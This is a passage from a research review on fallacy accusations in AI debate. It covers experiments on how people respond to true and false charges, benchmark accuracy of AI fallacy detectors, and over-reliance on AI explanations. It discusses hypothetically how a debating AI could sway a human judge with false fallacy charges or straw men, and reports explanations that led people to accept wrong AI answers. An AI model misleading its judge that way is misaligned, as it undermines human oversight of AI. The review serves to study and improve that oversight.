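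The logic-based correction reduced belief in the myth whether the correction came before or after it. The factual correction worked just as well after the myth but had no benefit before it. Cook reports that the differences between the two approaches were statistically significant, but cautions that this is one study and that other topics and fallacies need testing.

Order matters in debates because one side has to speak last. If the result carries over, a charge that comes with an explanation might still work after the accused side repeats its argument, while a correction that only states a fact might not. In the bridge debate, model B could explain that the engineer never examined the bridge, and the official would remember this when model A cited her again. But a debater can contest a charge, and the Instagram study included no reply to the correction. Any lasting effect could also make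 false charges hard to undo.

### An accuser who is always right

In all these experiments, the speaker who names the fallacy is defending the position that the science supports. The results therefore give some evidence of how people respond to correct charges, but they don't show whether people can tell correct charges from false ones.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Return to the judges who, without labels, rejected 60% of fallacious arguments and 30% of good ones. Suppose a correct charge makes a fallacious argument seem 0.31 standard deviations worse. (This borrows the size of the effect on attitudes to vaccination and climate action purely for illustration.) The judges will then reject 71% of fallacious arguments. What happens to their overall accuracy depends on how they respond to false charges, if the critic attacks every argument and 30% of the arguments are fallacious:

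| Effect of false charges | Good arguments rejected | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|
| No charges at all | 30% | 67% |
| False charges have no effect | 30% | 70% |
| False charges work as well as correct ones | 42% | 62% |

An experiment with only correct charges could not tell the last two rows apart.

No published experiment appears to have measured how it affects an audience's beliefs when a speaker claims that a good argument commits a named fallacy. The closest evidence is about other kinds of accusation, which differ from a fallacy charge in important ways.

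### Calling a true report fake

Some governments publish "fact checks" that imitate independent fact-checking to discredit criticism. Zavadskaya and Alyukov, in *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, tested the effect of this practice on 2,949 people in Russia in 2023. Participants read a pro-government or anti-government news story about either a missile attack in Ukraine or inflation. Some also read a second post that dismissed the story as fake and used images and links to support a rival account.

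On a scale from −2 to 2, the second post lowered the credibility of the original story by 0.25 on average. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a pro-government post attacking a story that held Russia responsible for the destruction. The other three combinations lowered credibility by between 0.16 and 0.24. A post that presents a false account of events as a fact-check can therefore lower a story's credibility at least as much as a post with a better case. The comparison is rough because each post attacked a different story, and Zavadskaya and Alyukov think the post with the largest effect also benefited from its appeal to national pride.

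Critics of the government who saw both a story and its supposed debunking also became less willing to say who was responsible for the war. Zavadskaya and Alyukov tentatively suggest that uncertainty gave these critics an excuse to avoid a risky judgement. The official judging the bridge faces no such danger, but doubt alone may still be enough for a false charge to succeed. If the people who want to open the bridge carry the burden of proof, Model B only has to convince the official that the engineer's opinion is too disputed to rely on, not that it is wrong.

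A false charge of fallacy may be easier to detect than a false report from a war. The Russian participants could not inspect the site of the missile attack, but a judge can often reread the argument. If the transcript records that the engineer inspected the bridge, the official can see that model B's objection is weak. The missing experiment would have to test whether judges do this in practice.

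### Accusing the critic of hypocrisy

"Whataboutism", a form of tu quoque, means responding to criticism by accusing the critic of similar faults. In the next study, the accusation is true but does little to answer the original argument. Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, asked 2,452 American adults to read about a future in which the United States criticises another country for either mistreating refugees or interfering in a French election. Depending on the version, the country makes no comment, denies the charge, or accuses the United States of double standards. When it accuses the United States, the text adds that independent fact-checkers have confirmed what it said about American conduct.

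| American conduct the country mentions | Fall in approval of the US criticism | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | Not significant |

Chow and Levin asked whether people approved of the government's behaviour and wanted sanctions. Hypocrisy is arguably relevant to both questions, so the falls are not necessarily mistakes. If people had been judging only whether the criticism was accurate, they should have ignored the reply, because America's treatment of refugees is no evidence about how another country treats them. The differences between the rows are more encouraging, since they suggest that people pay attention to how closely an accusation fits the case.

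People paid much less attention to who was making the accusation. Approval fell by 21 points when the accuser was Russia and by 22 when it was Germany, although Americans regard the two countries very differently. Chow and Levin suggest that the accuser's identity matters little because the accusation is about the audience's own country, so people can check it against what they already know. The same may hold for a debate, where everything model B says about the engineer can in principle be checked. If so, reminding the official that model B is arguing to win might do little to make its charges less persuasive.

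A follow-up study with 3,200 Americans included replies from the United States. In one reply, a spokesperson said that the other country was trying to distract people by "raising irrelevant issues". This was close to a fallacy charge without an explanation, and textbooks would call such a distraction a red herring. In the other, more substantive replies, the spokesperson admitted past faults and described reforms or, depending on the scenario, put American conduct in context or defended its motives.

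None of the answers significantly restored approval in the election scenario. In the refugee scenario, admitting fault recovered 11 points and giving context recovered 8, but Chow and Levin report no such benefit from the charge of irrelevance. That charge is the closest thing in these experiments to a bare label, and it seems to have had little effect, possibly because participants did not consider the issues irrelevant. The result suggests that model A would do better to answer "That is an appeal to authority" by producing the inspection report than by making a counter-charge.

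### Restating the argument under attack

A speaker who accuses an opponent of a fallacy usually restates the opponent's argument first, and can distort it in the process. Before calling model A's argument an appeal to authority, model B might say, "You claim that the bridge must be safe because an engineer said so." If model A claimed only that the engineer's inspection made safety likely, model B has committed a straw man.

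*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) studied how such distortions affect an audience. In three preregistered experiments, each with 200 people, participants read six short dialogues about which of two charities should receive a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated them accurately, misrepresented them, or did not restate them, and gave an argument for the other charity. Speaker B's argument was the same in all three versions, so only the restatement could explain any difference.

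A separate group of 81 people had earlier rated the accuracy of the restatements on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the faithful ones 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54, so the distortions were fairly noticeable to people who were asked to look for them.

Each experiment measured a different response to speaker B, again on 7-point scales:

| Response | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement |
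|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Reasonableness | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasiveness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants in the persuasion experiment said whether they agreed with the speaker and which charity they would choose. Misrepresenting the opponent's argument made no significant difference to either answer. Restating it accurately did not help speaker B on any measure, compared with not restating it at all.

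People therefore noticed that speaker B was being unfair and held it against the speaker, but not against the speaker's case. Younis considers this distinction sensible, since a person who argues unfairly can still have a good reason for choosing a charity. The distinction is less reassuring in a debate between AI models if only the verdict counts, because a judge who thinks less of model B but still votes for it doesn't penalize it for arguing unfairly.

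The experiments may also understate how much a distortion can persuade. After distorting the argument, Speaker B argued for the other charity without refuting the distorted version. A distortion persuades more when it supports a false charge of fallacy, because the restated argument really is bad and the charge against it sounds correct. But an audience that spots the distortion might dismiss the whole charge.

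Earlier experiments reviewed by Younis suggest that this depends on how closely people pay attention. Bizer and colleagues (2009) asked participants to choose between two fictional candidates, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state and would not affect them. Schumann and colleagues found that straw men lowered agreement with the speaker. French readers were also less likely to accept a distorted argument when the word *puisque* ("since") introduced it, possibly because the word drew attention to the claim that the opponent had really said it.

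A distorted version of a statement can still mislead people who have read the original. Somer-Topcu and Tavits (2020) compared people who read only a political party's own statement about immigration or the environment with people who also read a rival's distorted version of it. The distortion changed what readers thought the party's position was, even among the party's own supporters. In the bridge debate, giving the official a full transcript may therefore not be enough. The official would also have to compare model B's account with what model A said.

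A bad argument sometimes loses support even when no one points out its flaw. In three experiments reported in *Argument-stretching*, politicians who justified a policy with a slightly invalid argument lost support, and so did the policy. The proposed explanation is that people form a poor impression of the argument and become less satisfied with the justification as a whole. A false charge of fallacy is also a bad argument, so the accuser could lose support in the same way, provided the judge can tell that the charge is bad.

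The loss of trust that Younis found could also matter later, when the speaker makes an argument that relies on being believed. Politicians and colleagues keep their reputation from one argument to the next, unlike a model that each judge sees only once, under a name like "Debater B".

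## How accurately AI systems detect fallacies

A judge who encounters an AI debater only once cannot learn how often its accusations of fallacy are right, but researchers have measured this by testing AI systems on arguments that people had already labelled. The better systems catch most fallacies, but they also flag many good arguments, especially ones that resemble fallacies.

### From text to label

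Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, describe a typical detector, built for political debates. A user pastes in text, and a language model marks the start and end of each fallacious passage and labels it as one of six types: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope or slogan. The researchers scored the model against passages that people had marked in transcripts of US presidential debates. Its average F1 across the categories was 0.739.

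The detector can report only the fallacies on its fixed list. Straw man isn't on the list, so the detector would either miss a straw man or call it something else. Also, not every name on the list describes faulty reasoning. In one illustration, the detector labels a candidate's remark about "very divisive, dark things said about Muslims" an appeal to emotion. The wording is emotional, but the remark could still be true and relevant.

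Finding a fault and naming it are different skills. A detector might notice that a tunnel specialist's opinion about a bridge is poor evidence, but call the argument a hasty generalisation. It might also recognise an appeal to an expert but fail to notice that the expert is qualified. Singh and colleagues found that in 76.9% of their classifier's mistakes on fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, it had answered "none" rather than choosing the wrong fallacy. It was therefore worse at finding fallacies than at telling them apart.

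### Whose answer counts as correct

All these scores depend on human annotators, who often disagree. For the benchmark *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) took 200 texts from earlier datasets, discarded the old labels and discussed each text afresh. When they could defend more than one fallacy name for the same passage, they accepted them all. One text argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. This could be false causality, if the two results are unrelated, or causal oversimplification, if the earlier win helps but other things matter too.

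Four other people then labelled 20 of the texts. Their average F1 was 0.749 for whether a passage was fallacious, 0.352 for the broad kind of fallacy and 0.186 for the exact type. GPT-3.5, the best model tested, scored 0.627, 0.201 and 0.138 on the full set. That model is long obsolete, but the human scores, even allowing for the small sample, show how hard it is for people to agree on the exact type.

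Helwe and colleagues also define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, which is close to the definition that Hamblin attacked. A detector could apply their definition perfectly and still wrongly call arguments fallacious.

*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes a dataset that keeps its annotators' disagreements. Two experts read 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health, and marked 11,064 passages using 20 fallacy names. Over five rounds they discussed their differences and corrected mistakes, but kept both answers when both were reasonable. The work took about 380 person-hours. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their final agreement was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on what to call them. Agreement on individual types ranged from 0.34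 for cherry-picking to 0.71 for "doubt", which means questioning someone's credibility.

*FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) reports a competition that scored systems against the answers of two experts. The best system reached an F1 of 0.56 at listing the fallacies in each post. The experts partly disagreed about one post, which reported an American study of a fast-spreading mutation. Both marked the words "American study" as an appeal to authority, but one thought the rest of the post evaded the burden of proof, while the other marked only its last few words, as doubt. About 41% of the marked passages in the dataset are loaded language or appeals to emotion, so a good score partly reflects an ability to spot strong wording.

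Stricter instructions can improve agreement. Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, wrote "litmus tests" for 25 fallacies. Their example of a slippery slope is the claim that if we allow pet cats, someone will eventually have a pet alligator. To use that label, an annotator has to identify who starts the process, the starting event and the resulting event, and then check three things:

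- the text presents both events as intentional;
- it presents the second event as a more extreme version of the first;
- it presents the first event as an indirect cause of the second, which would not happen otherwise.

Three annotators trained in linguistics applied the tests. Blodgett and colleagues measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 for whether a clause contained a fallacy, and from 0.47 to 0.72 for which fallacy it was.

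Some of this agreement came from avoiding difficult cases. Blodgett and colleagues preferred fallacies that a reader can identify with little outside knowledge, so they dropped the ordinary straw man, which would have required annotators to know the opponent's real position. But testing a text's wording cannot show whether model A's engineer inspected the bridge.

The same study tested two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o correctly labelled one of 14 fallacies, and o1 correctly labelled three. Both scored 0.95 on the easier question of whether a clause contained any fallacy, but a program that always answered "none" would have been right more than 90% of the time because so few clauses contained one. The models' labels improved when they were asked to write out the elements of each fallacy, but not when they were given examples, perhaps because they looked for words similar to those in the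 examples.

### False alarms

The false-alarm rate is the share of good arguments that a detector flags as fallacious. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) measured it for a small classifier and two Llama models, using 150 good and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. The Llama models are older open models, much less capable than today's best. About 60% of the good arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which detectors may associate with fallacies.

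| Detector | Fallacies caught | Good arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, simple question | 100% | 74% |
| Llama 8B, simple question | 98.7% | 54% |
| Llama 70B, four examples | 99.3% | 34% |
| Llama 8B, four examples | 98.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 70B, detailed instructions | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama 8B, detailed instructions | 98% | 9.3% |
| Small classifier, ordinary training | 84% | 64% |
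| Small classifier, with matched pairs | 95.3% | 26.7% |

With a simple yes-or-no prompt asking whether an argument had a logical fallacy, the larger Llama model caught every fallacy but also wrongly flagged about three quarters of the good arguments. Better instructions removed most of those false alarms and hardly changed the number of fallacies caught.

After Singh added 703 matched pairs of good and fallacious arguments to its training data, the classifier raised fewer false alarms and caught a larger share of fallacies. In one pair, the good argument was that a plant died because it had received no sunlight for two weeks. The fallacious one was that the plant died shortly after someone played rock music, so the music must have killed it. By the formula for discrimination given earlier, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.3, so the classifier had become better at telling good arguments from fallacious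 ones, not just less likely to flag arguments.

It still misclassified some fair criticisms of a source's credibility, such as concerns about who had funded the research, as ad hominem attacks. A detector with this weakness might flag model B's correct warning that the builder is paying the engineer.

Some of the false alarms may be defensible. Two annotators checked 60 of the arguments and agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed, for example, about "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist", which one considered a false dichotomy and the other true by definition. Singh also trained each version of the classifier only once, so retraining might give somewhat different figures.

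### Good arguments that look like fallacies

Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged good arguments as fallacious far more often when they shared a fallacy's pattern of reasoning. To find out why, the researchers wrote two new arguments on the same topic for each fallacious comment. Both were meant to be sound, but only one used the fallacy's pattern. If a comment misused an authority, for example, one argument might cite a real expert and the other reason from consequences.

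The classifier labelled arguments with a different pattern as the fallacy matching that pattern 85.9% of the time, and as the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. If careful writing alone had caused the errors, the classifier should have made similar mistakes on both sets of arguments. It had learned to recognise patterns of reasoning, but not to distinguish proper from improper uses of them. Such a detector would tend to label any argument that cites an engineer as an appeal to authority.

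The researchers had used a language model to write these arguments, so they also looked for ones written by ordinary commenters. They found only 13 good arguments that used a fallacy's pattern. The classifier flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 other good arguments.

Newer language models had similar trouble. Asked to name the fallacy, if any, they flagged these shares of good arguments:

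| Model | Ordinary good comments | Good arguments using a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

None of these is its developer's strongest model, and all three answered without first reasoning step by step, so better systems may make fewer mistakes. The wording of the question also mattered. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether each argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the arguments with a fallacy's pattern less often than the ordinary comments, by 8 to 33 percentage points. Asking a critic to name a fallacy may therefore make it more likely to flag arguments that fit a well-known pattern, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

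Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition built around this problem. The organisers took arguments from Reddit and chose each good one because it resembled a particular fallacy. Entrants could submit systems to decide whether an argument was fallacious, to choose which of eight names fitted an argument known to be fallacious, or to do both. In Touché's published results (2026), the best system working from the text alone caught 78.3% of fallacies and flagged 16.9% of good arguments. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, caught 65.2% and flagged 17.8%.

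The organisers' baseline flagged 77.4% of the fallacious arguments, almost as many as the winner. But it also flagged 77.1% of the good arguments, so its flags were practically useless for distinguishing between them.

Systems in another part of the competition did much better. The winner caught 96.5% of fallacies and wrongly flagged 5.1% of good arguments. These systems worked from texts that the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct answers. In one original text, a driver has had bad experiences with two Hondas and concludes that the brand is overrated. In the rewritten version, the driver calls the two cars "all the proof anyone needs" and adds that every Honda ever made is the same. The rewriting turns an argument that people do make into the textbook kind that Boudry and colleagues say hardly anyone makes.

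Some arguments may be harder to classify correctly than even the unaided texts. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 26.2% of Touché's good arguments, compared with 16.3% of ordinary Reddit comments and 42.9% of the Reddit-based arguments they had written to match a fallacy's pattern. The winning system might therefore flag more than 16.9% of fair appeals to an expert.

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play a US Supreme Court justice questioning a lawyer. They planted one of ten kinds of flaw in the lawyer's last statement and checked whether the model's next question challenged it. The best models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught more than 80% of cases for seven of the ten kinds. All of them had trouble with misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. Telling the models to pick at small logical errors helped, but every statement had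 a flaw, so the study could not test whether this instruction also made them attack sound statements.

### How many flags are right

The earlier calculations for a careful and an eager critic assumed that 30% of arguments were fallacious. If fallacies are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's flags is correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 arguments are fallacious, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 25% of the other 80. It correctly flags 16 arguments and wrongly flags 20, so only 44% of its 36 flags are correct. Four of the 64 arguments it doesn't flag are fallacious.

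The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common fallacies are.

| Fallacious arguments per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 240 | 12% |
| 100 | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| 200 | 160 | 200 | 44% |
| 500 | 400 | 125 | 76% |

This detector's flags are more likely to be right than wrong only if at least 24% of the arguments are fallacious. Test sets, like Singh's, are often about half fallacious, so detectors look more trustworthy on them than they would be on most real text. In the documents that Blodgett and colleagues used to test models, only about 7% of clauses contained a fallacy. At that rate, about one in five of this detector's flags would be right.

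If half the arguments were fallacious, 82% of the flags from the winning system on Touché's unaided texts would be correct. That would fall to 54% if a fifth were fallacious and 34% if a tenth were. Nobody has measured the share of fallacious arguments in debates between capable AI models. If training makes the debaters avoid obvious fallacies, the share may be low, and even a detector that does well in competitions could be wrong in most of the cases it flags.

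When fallacies are uncommon, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are right more than catching the last few fallacies does. If the detector in the example caught all 20 fallacies instead of 16, half of its flags would be right. If it still caught 16 but wrongly flagged 10% of good arguments instead of 25%, two thirds of its flags would be right.

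## How the form of AI help changes a reader's judgement

A fallacy detector that is often wrong can still be useful if readers notice its mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on how it presents its findings. The main danger is *over-reliance*, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. In most experiments on over-reliance, people check facts rather than arguments, but an AI that critiques arguments could also give the kinds of help these experiments compare.

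### Four ways to warn the official

Suppose the official judging the bridge debate has an assistant, a third AI model that has no stake in who wins. It searches the city's records and finds no sign that the engineer cited by model A ever examined the bridge. It could tell the official in four ways:

| Form of help | What the official reads | What the official still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
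| Bare label | "Appeal to authority." | What is wrong with citing this engineer, if anything |
| Label with an explanation | "Appeal to authority: the engineer has never examined this bridge." | Whether the explanation is true |
| Question | "If the engineer has never examined this bridge, does it follow from her opinion that the bridge is safe?" | Whether she has examined it, and how much that matters |
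| Evidence alone | The city's log of inspections of the bridge, which does not contain her name | What the log implies about model A's argument |

Now suppose the assistant has made a mistake. The engineer did inspect the bridge last spring, but the log lists her under her firm's name. The bare label would look the same as before. The explanation would be false but sound specific and well informed. The question would rest on the same false assumption. Only the log might let the official recognise the firm's name and see that the argument was good. But the log takes the most effort to use, and it wouldn't help if nobody had recorded the inspection.

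### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared many forms of AI help on one task. Online participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and people working without it 75.1%.

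The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Only about 60% of its verdicts on these were right, and people did better without its help. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The table shows how often people in some of these groups judged the sentences correctly.

| What people saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
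|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | Better than unaided | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than unaided |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than unaided |

People who saw the reasoning and the verdict together did best when the assistant was right, but they also over-relied on it most when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. (One group saw two opposing outputs, as in a very short debate, which neither helped nor misled them.)

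Of these forms of help, the verdict alone is closest to a bare fallacy label. It helped when it was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, though a modest harm could easily go undetected in groups of this size. This is too little evidence to conclude that bare labels are safer than explained ones, but the experiment does count against the assumption that adding reasons to a verdict protects people from its mistakes.

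Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations did no harm because the assistant may have found good evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing people only the evidence leaves out that conclusion. Similarly, an assistant that found the engineer's inspection report but misread it would do better to show the official the report than to name a fallacy.

Evidence alone may have an advantage only when the AI is unreliable. Some of the other forms of help did better when the assistant was more confident. But the difficult sentences are probably the better guide to fallacy labels, because a detector's flags are often wrong too when fallacies are uncommon.

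The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly with the difficult sentences, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help. An official who judges debates every week may therefore need different help from one judging a first debate.

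### Explanations that make people accept more

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. An answer might give the location of a study or summarise its main finding. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the answers with plausible errors.

One group could read the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer and could not see the article. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the three paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who saw explanations accepted far more answers. The last two columns of this table are approximate because they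 are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

People given explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy held up only because most of the answers were correct. If half the answers had been wrong, the same rates of accepting right and wrong answers would have given an accuracy of about 82% with the article or the paragraphs, and 69% with the explanations.

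If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, discrimination (d′) is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations, so the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Response bias (c) differed much more. It was about 0.35 with the article, 0.07 with the paragraphs and 1.15 with the explanations, where a higher value means that people are more reluctant to reject an answer. The explanations seem to have worked mainly by making people more willing to accept answers.

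These explanations gave reasons to accept an answer, whereas an explained fallacy charge gives a reason to reject an argument. If people tend to go along with an explanation in either case, explained charges would make them reject more good arguments as well as more bad ones. Nobody has tested this extrapolation directly, but the missing experiment on labels in debates would.

The researchers had also instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct, so they read an advocate's case believing it came from a checker. An honest checker might have misled them less. A judge who mistakes a debater for a neutral assistant would be in the same position.

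People given the explanations trusted them no more than other people trusted the article or the paragraphs, so asking about that trust would not have exposed the problem. However, they had more trust in the AI system that had produced the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

The form of help mattered most for complicated answers. For short answers, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with three paragraphs accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article, perhaps because the paragraphs left out information they needed. This analysis was exploratory, but it may be relevant to arguments because judging one is probably more like checking a summary than a location.

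### Explanations that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) had already proposed a theory that fits both experiments. It argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the system, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The system can then be useful even if it is less accurate than the person, because the person has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails.

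Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let the reader check the AI's answer. For example, a system that classifies a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that most influenced it. That shows the reader something about how the system works, but not whether the review is fake. In the earlier experiments that Fok and Weld surveyed, explanations clearly helped teams of people and AI do better than either alone only when people could use the explanations to check the answer. In a few other experiments the teams also did better than either alone, but they did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

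Finding a flaw in an argument does not prove that its conclusion is false. If a drawn path crosses a wall, another path may still solve the maze. Likewise, the bridge may still be safe even though model A's argument fails.

Verification is usually a matter of degree. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment helped, but people who saw them still misjudged more than a quarter of the difficult sentences. If a web page is untrustworthy or irrelevant, the reader has to assess the evidence as well as the sentence.

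### From facts to reasoning

When people check a fact, the evidence usually lies outside the sentence, so an assistant can help by fetching it. When they check an argument, much of what they need may already be on the page. Showing the official a circular argument a second time would add nothing. The assistant has to point to something in it, and what counts as a checkable pointer depends on the fallacy:

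- For a formal fallacy, it can give a counterexample. "A man who has been running is hot too" lets a reader see at once that being hot doesn't prove a fever.
- For a straw man, it can quote what the opponent originally said next to the distorted version.
- For a circular argument, it can put the premise and the conclusion side by side.
- For an appeal to a doubtful expert, it can supply records of the expert's training and of what the expert examined.

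False cause and slippery slope are harder to judge from a quotation, because a quotation rarely includes the background knowledge needed to tell whether one event probably caused another or will lead to another. An assistant can supply some of that knowledge, such as how often people recover from a cold without treatment, but the reader still has to weigh it. The lesson about evidence therefore seems likely to apply to some fallacies better than others.

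There is little direct evidence on reasoning. Fok and Weld's survey includes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people solved logical reasoning problems with AI advice. People and AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

People may also fail to check even when they could. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people used AI to answer logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Only a small fraction used it to double-check their own logic, and users misjudged how well they had done. One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes people feel they understand a problem they haven't worked through, so they have little reason to look further.

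### Questions in place of explanations

A question might get people to do some of that work. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this on reasoning in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, which makes their experiment one of the most relevant to fallacy labels. The published abstract gives 204 participants, while MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives 210.

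Participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They received either no feedback, an ordinary AI explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, or the same kind of information phrased as a question. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, shows an example of the interface. The statement in the example is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because a British equality bill was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions must fail too.

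This question helps the reader notice a hasty generalisation without naming it. It points out the gap between the premise and the conclusion, and the reader decides whether the gap matters. A bare label supplies the judgement that the argument is flawed, but the reader still has to find the gap.

People who saw questions from an AI were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who saw explanations or got no feedback. They also wanted more information before making up their minds.

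This result is hard to apply to a critic that makes mistakes, because the AI system in the experiment was always correct. A participant who obeyed it would have judged every statement correctly, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. A question based on a mistaken analysis might mislead people less than a mistaken explanation, because they have to answer it themselves. Or it might mislead them more, because they may not notice that it contains a claim.

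The reported gain is for flawed statements, so the questions may only have made people more suspicious of every argument. People also wanted more information, which could reflect either careful thought or general doubt. In either case, an official deciding about lorries would benefit from a habit of asking for the inspection report, provided they believed it when they read it.

Questions can also fail because the reader doesn't need them. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions, such as whether the patient's age was relevant, to a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work. Six spine specialists who tried it thought the questions would do little to help them reflect, because they already considered some of the factors and regarded others as unimportant.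 But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or could help less experienced clinicians.

The specialists think a good question raises something the person would not otherwise have considered, and that the person should be able to answer it and act on the answer. By that standard, "Is this an appeal to authority?" is a poor question, and "When did the engineer last examine this bridge?" is a much better one, at least if the official can look up the date.

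Fischer and colleagues also tried having a language model write the questions. A few of the questions mentioned medical measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that did not appear in the patient data. A similar error in the bridge debate could make the official think somebody had reported a crack when nobody had.

It is unclear whether a question teaches people anything lasting. In a four-week study, people judged whether news items were real or fake, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The 67 participants were 21% more accurate at finding fake news with its help, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI's impact on cognitive ability*. But the paper on the study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), reports that they developed no lasting skill at telling true from false.

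The paper also compared the chatbot's conversation styles with how accurate people were before it helped them. This accuracy tended to be higher among people whose conversations included guided questions (a correlation of 0.46) and lower among people who were told the answer at the start (−0.31). This fits the idea that people learn from guided questions but not from being told the answer. But the researchers did not assign people to different conversation styles, so people who were already better at the task may have had conversations with more questions.

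### What people make of text without a highlight

A tool that marks fallacies also implies that the unmarked text is free of them. The browser extension Iffy-Or-Not highlights fallacies, suggests web searches and poses questions. Lim and colleagues designed it to help people reach their own conclusions instead of giving them a verdict on whether a post is true. They told users that its fallacy detection was about 84% accurate.

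A highlight is still a kind of verdict. Of the 18 people who tried the extension, most said they had avoided the argument from fallacy, but three said they had committed it. One participant feared that text without a highlight would look sound, a risk that researchers call the implied truth effect. Users generally became more attentive to the comments they read and more cynical about them.

Interviews with 18 people can show that these reactions occur, but not how common they are. Three of the 18 admitted to the mistake. If they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The mistake may be more common than admissions of it, because people who wrongly infer that a claim is false often don't notice themselves doing it. The interviews also can't show whether the increased attention made anyone's judgements more accurate.

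Some earlier experiments that measured behaviour give more reason for concern about simple labels. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to adopt an AI system's credibility ratings of posts, even when their own first impression had been right and the AI was wrong.

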